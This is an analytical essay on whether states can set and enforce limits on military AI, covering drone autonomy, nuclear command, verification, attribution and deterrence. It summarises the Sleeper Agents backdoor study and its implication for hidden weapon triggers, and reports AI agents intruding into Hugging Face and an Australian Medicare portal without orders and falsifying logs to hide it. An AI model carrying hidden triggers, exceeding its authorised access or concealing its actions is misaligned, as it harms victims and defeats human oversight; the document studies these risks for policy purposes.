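The best place for a line seems to be between stage 3 and stage 4, because at stage 4 the drone no longer needs the operator's approval and will attack unless the operator stops it. US Defense Department policy classifies a stage 4 drone as an autonomous weapon, since it can attack without further action by the operator, but does not ban such weapons. Another government might argue that a person who can veto an attack is in control of it. The drone's hardware is identical at both stages, and the only difference may be one software setting.

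At stage 5, the written rules are the same as at stage 4, but the operator no longer has time to consider vetoing every attack. If each drone finds a possible target every two minutes, 20 drones find ten a minute. An operator who needs ten seconds to judge each target can examine only six a minute, so the other four attacks go ahead without review.

At stage 6, the number of attacks without human control depends on how heavily the enemy jams the drones' communications. If jamming cuts the link to 10% of the drones, those drones attack with no possibility of a veto. Heavier jamming could raise that share to 80% without any change in the army's software or orders, so the enemy would have helped to cause the violation it might want to punish.

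An army could go through all seven stages in a couple of years without taking a step that anyone would fight a war over. It would have a respectable military reason for each one, such as overcoming jamming or a shortage of pilots. Salami tactics exploit this weakness to get around a rule, but the army may only be trying to make its drones work.

### The decision to launch nuclear weapons

The only limit on military AI that the United States and China have stated jointly concerns nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and the White House announced that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. Russia has not joined either one. The 2024 statement is a single sentence that does not define human control or set a penalty for giving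 it up.

A machine that could both decide to launch missiles and launch them would plainly cross this line, and no state is known to have given AI that authority. Even the Soviet Perimeter system left the final step to officers in a bunker.

The borderline cases arise earlier, when leaders are learning about an attack and considering how to respond. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut et al., 2023) reports that the United States, Russia and China already use AI in their nuclear operations. For example, one program could identify radar signals as incoming missiles, a second could estimate how many will hit missile silos, and a third could rank the possible responses. A president with six minutes to decide might then pick the response at the top of the list. A person would have made the decision, as the statement requires, but everything he knew about the attack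 would have come from software, and he would have had no time to check it.

Governments could try to extend the rule to warning and advice, but they would then have to distinguish between kinds of software. Few people would object to a program that filters birds out of a radar picture, which might prevent a false alarm. A program that gives the president a 97% probability of an attack is much more worrying, though the two may be technically similar.

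Leaders also have their own reasons to respect this limit. They rarely want to give up the power to decide on nuclear war, and doing so brings little military advantage unless they fear that an attack will kill them before they can respond. The statement is therefore good evidence that rivals can agree on a limit for AI, but it gives little reason to think that a threat could make them keep a limit they disliked.

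### Attacks on a rival's nuclear forces

An attack that destroyed missile silos or submarines would be as obvious as any act of war, and a state could threaten nuclear retaliation for it without mentioning AI. Before responding, the victim would not need to know whether software had helped plan the attack.

A smaller attack of roughly this kind has already happened. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia on trucks to attack several air bases where Russia kept long-range bombers. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and perhaps half of those destroyed. Ukraine's security service said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along their planned routes.

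The bombers could carry nuclear weapons, so the attack arguably crossed Russia's declared red line. But Russia had also used the same types of bomber to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities, so Ukraine could call them normal military targets. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Anyone who wanted to draw a line against AI-enabled attacks on nuclear forces would have to decide whether this attack was an unpunished violation or an ordinary act of war.

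Searching for nuclear forces is even harder to classify. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that a Chinese firm claimed to have tracked American B-52 bombers on patrol near Venezuela, as well as more than 100 US warships, by cross-checking large amounts of flight and shipping data. American officials doubted that such firms could penetrate the communications of stealth aircraft. B-52s can carry nuclear weapons, so the firm was, by its own account, tracking part of the American nuclear force. But intelligence agencies have tracked rival countries' bombers and submarines since the 1940s.

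If the line forbids tracking nuclear forces, every major nuclear power crossed it long ago. If it forbids only the attack, a state can spend years using AI to find all its rival's launchers without crossing it. Once the missiles are in the air, it is too late for the rival to prevent that use of AI.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 18, 2026) describes how the military reacted. Israel National News summarizes that account in detail in *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Four sources said the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said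 armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air.

Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report and found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had produced it with an AI chatbot. The analyst had asked the chatbot about intelligence that the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii had supplied on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

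The military called off the operation. One source told CNN the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was commercial or government-made. A former senior official said the difference was small, since the internal tools were mostly copies of commercial ones.

The account relies on anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command responded to CNN's questions. How close the two countries came to fighting is a matter of opinion. A boarding might have led to an exchange of fire, or only to a furious protest from Beijing after the Americans opened the containers and found something harmless.

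The episode crossed only the first of the four lines, the one against any military use of AI. No weapon chose its own target, the chatbot had no part in a decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Chinese cargo ship was not part of China's nuclear forces. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* stresses that people, not the chatbot, decided to intercept the ship. A rule requiring human control over every use of force would have permitted the whole sequence, from the first question to the planes taking off.

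The analyst crossed the first line by asking the chatbot an ordinary question, as colleagues did many thousands of times that day. Turning notes into a standard report is among the most harmless military uses of AI, but it may have made the error harder to notice because the result looked like any other intelligence report.

A new rule requiring people to check any AI-assisted intelligence before acting on it would have to specify how thoroughly and when they must check. People did check this report, but they caught the error alarmingly late. One of CNN's sources said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Even if only one prompt in a million led to a serious false report, 20 million prompts would produce about 20 of them.

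A threat from China would have been of limited use here even with a perfectly clear line. The officers who sent the aircraft believed they were stopping a nuclear shipment, so they were not weighing the gains of a forbidden act against its punishment. A general fear of war with China might have made someone check the report again, and perhaps it did, but China could not have deterred the Americans from a mistake they did not know they were making.

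### How states have made lines before

Some limits on weapons have lasted even though they looked arbitrary at first. Scharre and Lamberth studied attempts at arms control from antiquity to the present to find out why some succeed. They count an attempt as a success if it restrains states in practice, with or without a treaty. They conclude that success depends on what they call desirability and feasibility.

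Whether governments want to ban a weapon depends on how useful it is compared with how horrible it seems. They mostly care about their own security, so they seldom give up a weapon that offers a decisive advantage, however cruel it is. They are more willing to ban one that causes needless suffering, kills indiscriminately or makes a crisis more dangerous, especially if they can do without it. During the First World War, Germany had a saw-edged bayonet that was only slightly more useful than an ordinary one, and withdrew it after reports that enemy troops were torturing and killing soldiers they caught with it.

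A desirable limit is feasible if states understand clearly what it forbids, can obey it in a real war and can tell whether others are obeying. It also helps if only a few states have to agree. Earlier bans can prepare the way for later ones, as ancient prohibitions on poison probably did for the modern ban on chemical weapons.

Complete bans have usually worked better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Before the Second World War, states tried to limit how submarines could attack merchant ships and where aircraft could drop bombs, and both limits collapsed. Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities because he feared that Britain would bomb German ones. Then German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain retaliated, and the restraint ended. The approval rule for drones also allows a weapon but restricts how armies use it, and faulty software could cause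 a drone to break the rule by accident.

The ban on blinding lasers is the best precedent for a new boundary. In 1995 states agreed to prohibit laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used them widely. The ban allows dazzlers, which blind a person only temporarily. There is no sharp physical boundary between the two, since a laser that dazzles someone at 500 meters might cause permanent damage at 50. The agreement therefore defines the banned weapons by what they are designed to do. Scharre and Lamberth think that such rules suit new technologies better than technical specifications, which soon go out of date.

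This is a serious answer to the drone example. The seven stages show that autonomy comes in degrees, but so does the power of a laser, and states agreed on a limit there anyway. They could similarly agree to prohibit weapons designed to attack people without human approval, and accept some doubtful cases.

A ban on autonomous weapons differs from the ban on blinding lasers mainly in what armies would have to give up. The laser ban took little away, since armies can still dazzle or shoot their enemies. But if drones have to wait for human approval, an army loses them whenever the enemy jams the link, and no other drone does the same job as cheaply. Both armies in Ukraine use fiber-optic cables to avoid jamming, but these help only within the length of the cable. If a limit on autonomous weapons is unlikely to hold in a war, the reason is probably their usefulness more than the difficulty of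 defining them.

Scharre and Lamberth reject a ban on all military AI as impractical but think limits on particular uses may be possible. The rule on nuclear launch decisions has the best chance of succeeding by their criteria, because states lose little by obeying it, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and its central idea can be stated in one sentence. Its main weakness is that rivals could not observe a violation. Limits on autonomous weapons do worse on almost every criterion because the weapons are valuable, cheap and already widespread.

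They also suggest that states worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, whoever or whatever steers them, because drones are easier to see than software. This would be a much clearer limit than any rule about approval. The idea was perhaps realistic when they proposed it in October 2022, but Ukraine and Russia now depend on such drones and build them by the million, so a ban would take away one of their main weapons.

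Scharre and Lamberth observe that states find it easier to renounce a weapon before their armed forces depend on it, and warn that AI might be hard to remove once in use. States renounced blinding lasers in 1995, before their armed forces depended on them. Four years of rapid adoption have made it much harder to renounce AI in targeting and drones, though probably not AI with authority to launch nuclear weapons.

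### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the ban on blinding lasers. In early September 2026 they agreed on a non-binding text, which The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) called a breakthrough. The text set out possible elements of an agreement but left open whether that agreement would be legally binding.

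The convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from November 16 to 21, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the mandate refers to developing an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

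About 100 countries supported binding rules on autonomous weapons, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Since the conference decides by consensus, a few objections were enough to block them. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) cites a report in *The Guardian* that Russia dragged out the talks to prevent stricter limits. It also lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one. Ukraine has as much reason as any country to want autonomous drones, so its position is some evidence that armies which need these weapons might still agree to limit them. However, a government can support a rule in Geneva while expecting others to block it.

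Campaigners were disappointed, mainly because the rules may not be binding, but that may matter less than they think. Scharre and Lamberth find that an agreement's legal status seems to make little or no difference to whether states obey it, particularly in wartime. States broke binding rules on gas in the First World War and on bombing in the Second, and they have kept some informal understandings for decades. Whether the main military powers take part matters more, and the three countries that objected all have very advanced weapons.

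It is also unclear what the instrument would forbid. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said the talks would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under existing humanitarian law and which they can only regulate. Such an agreement would probably contain a short list of bans and a longer list of conditions on other weapons. Conditions such as adequate human control can improve how armies test and use their weapons, but an enemy would find it hard to tell during a war when an army had broken them.

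The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes a simpler rule that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and any whose effects are unpredictable. The first ban comes closest to a rule like "no gas". It would still allow automatic guns on ships and drones that hunt for radars. Drones that attack vehicles would be the doubtful case, because armies could describe almost any of them as targeting trucks rather than people, even though most trucks in a war have people in them.

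## Detecting a violation and identifying who did it

According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even if the two presidents agreed on exact wording, each would still need a way to detect violations by the other's armed forces.

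The less likely a rival is to detect a violation, the harsher the punishment has to be to deter it. False accusations weaken a threat too. Let p be the probability of punishment for a state that breaks the limit, and q the probability for a state that obeys it. The state gains from obeying only if

G < (p − q) × L

A government has little reason to obey if it expects to be punished whatever it does. For example, if a suspicious rival would punish 60% of violators and 50% of innocent states, a violation raises the risk of punishment by only 10 percentage points, so the loss from punishment, L, has to exceed 100 to outweigh a gain of 10.

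### How monitors recognize a nuclear explosion

Satellites can detect a nuclear explosion in the open air by its flash, which has two peaks because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball. Seismologists can usually tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, since an explosion pushes outward in every direction while an earthquake comes from rock sliding along a fault. Radioactive gases can then confirm that the explosion was nuclear. North Korea's first test, in October 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton, but more than 20 seismic stations in the international monitoring network recorded it. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected xenon from the explosion.

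Detection is sometimes inconclusive. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa. A White House panel thought it was probably not a nuclear explosion, but many intelligence analysts suspected an Israeli test, and the dispute remains unresolved. A bomb used in war would be easier to confirm because it would also leave a ruined target.

Secret underground tests were the hardest to detect. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, describes how the United States and the Soviet Union argued in early 1963 over a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. If one of 20 suspicious tremors in a year was a secret test, three random inspections would have a 15% chance of finding it and seven would have a 35% chance. Neither number came from a technical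 expert; each reflected a government's political judgment about how much doubt it could accept. The two governments failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

### A change that nobody outside can see

An army could update its drones' software overnight to let them attack without waiting for approval. No satellite or seismometer would record the change.

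An enemy could look for indirect signs. It might jam the radio link and see whether the drones still attacked, but a drone would also attack if an operator had already locked it on to a target. Capturing a drone and examining its software would give much better evidence, but it would show only what that drone was running when it crashed, and the army could change the rest of the fleet the same day. The enemy might also find a setting that permits attacks without approval but be unable to tell whether anyone had ever used it.

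Even inspectors with full access to a weapon's software might miss a violation. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year given was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A weapon could similarly wait for approval in every test but act without it after receiving a wartime signal. Inspectors who did not know the signal would probably never see the change.

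### Why inspections are so hard to accept

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, concludes from difficulties like these that any agreement to limit military AI is "fundamentally unverifiable". In nuclear arms control, a state could usually see the weapons that an agreement limited, since satellites could photograph silos and submarines under construction. Work on AI happens indoors, mostly for civilian purposes. Nobody can tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it is running, and a determined state could easily disguise that code's purpose. Lin thinks verification would stay daunting even with highly intrusive inspections. He advises states to concentrate on using AI safely in their own nuclear forces rather than rely on mutual promises to keep it out.

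He also notes that people generally cannot interpret the vast number of parameters in an advanced AI model. This makes his case stronger than his remark about code suggests, because an inspector with the right files might still be unable to predict what the model would do in battle.

The inspected state may also object to inspections because the access a rival needs to be sure of its compliance can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a war. Suppose Russian inspectors examined a Ukrainian drone to check that it waited for approval, and learned that it recognized tanks by the outline of their turrets. Russia could cover its turrets with boxes the following week. Daley cites research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this problem explains why arms control is so rare.

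Violations are harder to detect when permitted and forbidden activities share a building. Missile silos are large and fixed, and they have few other uses. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory may contain legitimate trade secrets. Daley places data centers between these two cases. They are big industrial sites with a visible power supply, but the same chips may serve a chatbot, a weapons laboratory and an intelligence agency.

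He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every AI training run above a certain size in advance. A monitor might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. From this it could also work out how quickly the monitored country can mobilize its computers, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do secret work and how a leading company trains its models. Better analysis, perhaps with AI, would help the monitor detect cheating but would also let it infer more secrets from the same records.

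Daley thinks these difficulties make each other worse. A government worried about spying restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain. Opponents of the agreement point to that uncertainty and demand stricter checks, which increase the worry about spying. An improvement in monitoring could therefore make an agreement harder to reach. This is plausible, but nobody has yet tried to negotiate such an agreement, and nuclear negotiators sometimes overcame similar fears.

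### Proposals for making verification work

Daley's main proposal is "filterability", under which inspectors would learn only whether a state is complying, and that state could check what they had collected and kept. For example, chips might produce a cryptographic record proving that a training run stayed below the limit without revealing what the run was for. He also wants both countries to test such methods together before they negotiate, so that neither can later exaggerate or hide the methods' flaws. Scientists spent two decades doing this for the nuclear test ban, which is far too slow for AI. He admits that it remains conjecture whether filterability could work against a hostile state.

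Mauricio Baker is more hopeful in his 2023 study of nuclear verification. He thinks that, with enough preparation, verifying limits on AI development could become no harder than the verification problems that nuclear arms control managed successfully. But he mainly considers development that needs thousands of specialized chips. Monitoring those chips would reveal little about how an army uses the finished software, which in a drone can run on a single small chip.

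In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a scheme closer to the military problem, for verifying a ban on autonomous weapons. Each control station would record what the operator saw and ordered during an attack. A computer would turn the record into a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the record. The army would keep the record secret and give the hash to an international body. If another state later questioned the attack, the army would have to produce the record, and inspectors would check that it matched the hash.

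If 5% of an army's attacks had no human approval and inspectors examined the records of 50 attacks chosen at random, they would have about a 92% chance of picking at least one unapproved attack. The army would reveal only those 50 records, not its software or its whole campaign. This seems the most promising way to check human control of weapons, because inspectors would look for evidence that a person acted instead of trying to prove what a machine could do.

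It still has serious gaps. The hash shows that nobody changed the record afterwards, but not that the record was accurate when it was made. An army could have a clerk press the approval button for every attack, or deny having launched a drone. The army would also have to hand over battle records during or soon after a war, when it would be least willing to do so.

### What cyberattacks show about attribution

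Governments have dealt with cyberattacks for decades. These attacks usually cause damage or steal files, so they should be easier to detect than a changed setting in a drone. Even so, victims often take months to notice them or to say publicly who was responsible.

| Attack | Public attribution | Delay | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, November 2014 | The United States blamed North Korea in December 2014 | 25 days | Sanctions on three organizations and ten people |
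| NotPetya, June 2017 | Britain and the United States blamed Russia in February 2018 | Seven and a half months | Sanctions, and criminal charges against six officers in 2020 |
| SolarWinds, discovered in December 2020 | The United States blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service in April 2021 | Four months after discovery, 13 months after the first infected updates | Sanctions and the expulsion of ten diplomats |

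The Sony attackers wiped thousands of computers and published private emails, apparently because of a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. American officials were able to blame North Korea quickly, partly because they had already broken into its networks, according to *The New York Times*. They could not publish the evidence they found there without revealing how they got it, and some independent experts doubted the accusation.

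NotPetya started as an infected update to Ukrainian accounting software and spread around the world, disabling companies such as the shipping firm Maersk. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. Sanctions on a few officers and agencies cost Russia almost nothing by comparison. The SolarWinds attackers also hid their malware in a software update, but they used it to spy on American government agencies and companies, and the United States spies on other countries too.

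Attackers can also plant false evidence. Malware that disrupted the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained fragments meant to make it look North Korean. The United States later charged Russian officers with the attack. In the inequality, planting false evidence lowers p for the attacker and raises q for someone else.

A government may not even know whether anyone has attacked it. In November 2026, technical failures disrupted American banking, national security systems and more than 18,000 flights. The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026) reports that the top US intelligence official called them separate outages caused by maintenance and technical changes. Security experts suspected that companies were rushing to fix software flaws that AI tools had found. Officials repeatedly said that the failures were not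 deliberate, according to PBS News' *Mounting tech disruptions raise concerns about U.S. cybersecurity* (2026), but a senator still wanted the administration to brief Congress. During a crisis with China, people might have been much less willing to believe that the failures were accidental.

Many specialists think deterrence has failed against spying, theft and minor sabotage but has held against the most destructive cyberattacks. The failures are hard to dispute. In 2018, US Cyber Command adopted a strategy of constantly disrupting hostile hackers, largely because threats of punishment were not stopping them.

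The threat of retaliation may deter the most severe cyberattacks, but the evidence is uncertain. No known cyberattack on the United States has caused mass deaths, and NATO has said since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its promise of collective defense. Russia has been bolder against Ukraine, which was less able to punish it. In December 2015, hackers widely believed to be Russian cut off power to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours. Armies have likewise used poison gas mostly against enemies who could not retaliate with gas.

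But governments may have avoided the worst attacks for other reasons. Such attacks are difficult, their effects can spread to the attacker's own country, and attackers seldom gain much from them outside a war. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese hackers had kept access to some critical infrastructure for at least five years, apparently so they could disrupt it in a future conflict. If so, China has not given up destructive attacks, though fear of retaliation may be one reason it has not carried them out.

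Deterrence probably helps prevent the most destructive cyberattacks, because a blackout that killed thousands of people would lead to a huge investigation and strong demands for revenge. But most military uses of AI are more like small cyber intrusions, and experiments by Kreps and Schneider suggest that the public would be slow to support escalation over them.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

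The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 added a new difficulty, because no person had told them to attack the company. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20. Identifying the source was very fast for a cyberattack, but it depended on OpenAI being able and willing to search its own records.

Another OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal in June, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, so for about three months it could not have protested or retaliated.

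From outside, an unintended intrusion by AI agents can look just like a deliberate attack. Nearly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face breach and falsified logs to try to hide their activity, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. An investigator would normally take falsified logs as a sign that somebody meant to do harm. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that agents entering sensitive infrastructure were not part of a deliberate attack.

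Retaliating against a government for an intrusion it did not order would do little to deter the next accident. The threat of retaliation could still make governments and companies more careful, if better controls could prevent such intrusions. A rule that excused every unordered intrusion would also be easy to abuse, because a government could order an attack and then blame a runaway agent.

International law suggests a way to hold a government responsible without proving who carried out an attack. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice did not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had given no warning. A state could apply the same standard to AI agents and judge a foreign government by what it did once it knew what the agents were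 doing. The state would demand that the government stop the agents, preserve their records and warn other victims, and would punish the government for refusing or for hiding the incident.

The other approach is to demand compensation whatever the intention. Under a 1972 convention, a state is liable for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, even if nobody was careless. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million Canadian dollars. The convention also covers launches by private companies. A similar rule for AI agents would give governments a reason to supervise their companies without requiring the victim to prove intent. The victim would still have to show whose agent caused the damage, which is easy with a satellite but may be very hard with software that anyone can download.

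### The US-China incident channel

On September 25, 2026, after Xi visited Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. The two countries also started a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Before the November summit, Bessent said the channel would carry direct alerts about serious incidents and that the two sides would share methods for testing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

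The summit produced few visible results. On November 20, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not say what they would be or when they would apply. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, had told AFP before the summit that the channel's value would depend on whether its text defined an "incident" and on who sat at each end, and Trump's announcement did not address either point.

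Specialists who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. The Medicare intrusion would meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold might produce so many messages that officials stopped reading them carefully. If the threshold were high, a government might have to discover a suspicious intrusion by itself.

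Governments would also have to know about the incidents. Triolo says both countries first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report them. If a company took three months to report an intrusion, as happened in Australia, its government could not send a warning during those months.

A claim that an intrusion was an accident would also be easy to fake. The government making it could support it with the agent's records, but those might reveal how its most advanced models work, which is also the problem with inspections. Warning the other side before it discovers the intrusion would be more convincing, since a government that ordered the attack would usually want to keep it secret.

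Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis. Their armed forces already have some practice at this. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a working group on crisis communication met in Washington on November 2 and 3, and officers held maritime safety talks in Shanghai later that month.

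These contacts have failed at tense moments. According to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, the maritime meetings stopped in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

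## Whether retaliation could cost more than AI use gains

Even a government that caught every violation would need a punishment that harms the violator more than the violation helps it. The natural punishment is to respond in kind, but retaliating with AI is a much weaker threat than retaliating with nuclear weapons.

### Two games

Suppose that a country gains 5 by using a nuclear weapon and loses 100 if the victim retaliates. Retaliation would leave it with −95, compared with 0 for doing nothing. Even a 5% chance of retaliation would cancel the expected gain.

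In the AI game, two rivals each decide whether their armed forces will use AI. A country that uses it alone gains 5, and the other loses 5. If both use it, their advantages cancel out, but each still pays for its systems and risks more accidents, so each loses 1. For either country, the results are:

| | Rival refrains | Rival uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Country refrains | 0 | −5 |
| Country uses AI | 5 | −1 |

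If the rival refrains, the country gets 5 by using AI and 0 by refraining. If the rival uses AI, the country gets −1 by using it too and −5 by refraining. Using AI is therefore better whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both use AI and get −1 each, although they would get 0 each if both refrained.

A threat to respond in kind would work if the rival believed that refraining would spare it, because it would then be choosing between −1 and 0. But in a single round, the country making the threat does best by using AI even if the rival refrains, so the rival has no reason to expect to be spared. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, notes that a deterrent threat has to include reassurance that compliance will not be punished. Nuclear threats are hard to believe because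 retaliating would hurt the country that retaliates, whereas a threat to use AI is easy to believe but doesn't deter, because the country would use AI anyway.

### When restraint can last

Rivals usually deal with each other for many years, which gives them more to lose. Suppose each refrains as long as the other does, but uses AI forever after the first breach. Let w be the weight that a government gives to the next period compared with the present one. A breach gains 5 now and costs 1 in every later period, so it is worth

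5 − (w + w² + w³ + …) = 5 − w / (1 − w)

This is zero or less if w is at least 5/6 (about 0.83). If each period is a year, a government meets this condition when it discounts the next year by no more than 17%, which a stable government at peace might well do.

If a breach goes undetected for three periods, the violator collects 5 in each of them before the punishment starts. Restraint then requires w³ to be at least 5/6, so w, the weight given to the next period, must be at least about 0.94. An army that could lose a war within months will give next year much less weight than that.

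The required weight also depends on how much each side loses when both use AI. If each lost 5 instead of 1, a weight of 0.5 would be enough. If they lost nothing, no weight would be enough, because the threatened punishment would do no harm.

The model leaves out false accusations. If each period brings a 5% chance that one side wrongly believes the other has cheated, w has to be about 0.88, and restraint will break down after 20 periods on average. The threat of permanent punishment is also hard to believe, since both countries would gain by forgiving the breach and starting again. The model includes only two governments, but military AI also involves private companies and other countries. It treats use as all or nothing, though armies adopt AI in small steps. It also keeps payoffs fixed, though an early advantage might decide a war and leave no later rounds for punishment.

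### What AI adds to drones

The clearest evidence of AI's military value comes from Ukraine. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that autonomous navigation raised drones' success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, so one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. These figures come from interviews with officers and manufacturers, not controlled tests. A plausible explanation for the improvement is that the software keeps steering when jamming cuts the radio link and requires less skill from the operator.

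A guidance module costs $50 to $100, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. If a $500 drone succeeds 15% of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. If adding a $100 module raises the success rate to 75%, each hit costs $800. Under these assumptions, an army that gave up the module would pay about four times as much per hit.

Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024 but bought only 10,000 AI-enhanced ones. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. At the success rates above, that would triple the hits from the same number of drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) gave a more skeptical assessment, describing only limited AI functions in new drones.

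AI drones have since become more capable and more common. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) cites a weapons expert who says that Ukraine can send hundreds of Hornet drones toward a general area over 100 miles away and let AI direct them to targets. Russia deploys AI drones too, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). The head of a Ukrainian drone company told NPR that far superior capabilities can make an army "10,000 times more effective", but he has a financial interest in the claim because his company sells the drones. CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed.

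Drones have mostly helped the defender. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) reports that since late 2023 neither Russia nor Ukraine has been able to mass troops or heavy equipment within 30 kilometers of the front. AI also helps detect incoming drones. Ukraine's network of $500 listening stations can recognize a drone by its sound from up to 4.8 kilometers away. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* credits Ukrainian interceptor drones with blunting Russian air attacks in 2026. The think tank CEPA calls Ukraine's "drone wall" effective but not decisive, partly because units don't have enough drones.

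In 2026 drones began to help attackers as well. Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days in February, and CFR's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* attributes this largely to its expanded drone operations. But the Institute for the Study of War also credits better planning, strikes on Russian air defenses and Russia's loss of Starlink satellite internet. It expects Ukraine's advantage to last only until Russia adapts. If the balance can shift this quickly, neither army can safely stop improving its drones.

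Ukraine might not want mutual restraint. Russia has far more soldiers, so the Ukrainian military's main technological aim is to replace people in combat with machines. If Ukraine does better when both armies use AI than when neither does, a Russian threat to respond in kind would not deter it.

### What AI adds to targeting

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, they struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with help from the Maven system, and 13,000 within a month (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested and ranked hundreds of targets. Planning that used to take days or weeks took minutes or seconds.

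Hours before the bombing began, the Trump administration announced a ban on Anthropic's products in government, with six months to phase them out, but the military kept using Claude. Commanders had reportedly become so dependent on it that, if Anthropic told them to stop, the administration would use its legal powers to keep the model until a replacement was ready. A government that would not give up one company's model during a war, despite its own ban, is unlikely to give up all military AI because a rival objects.

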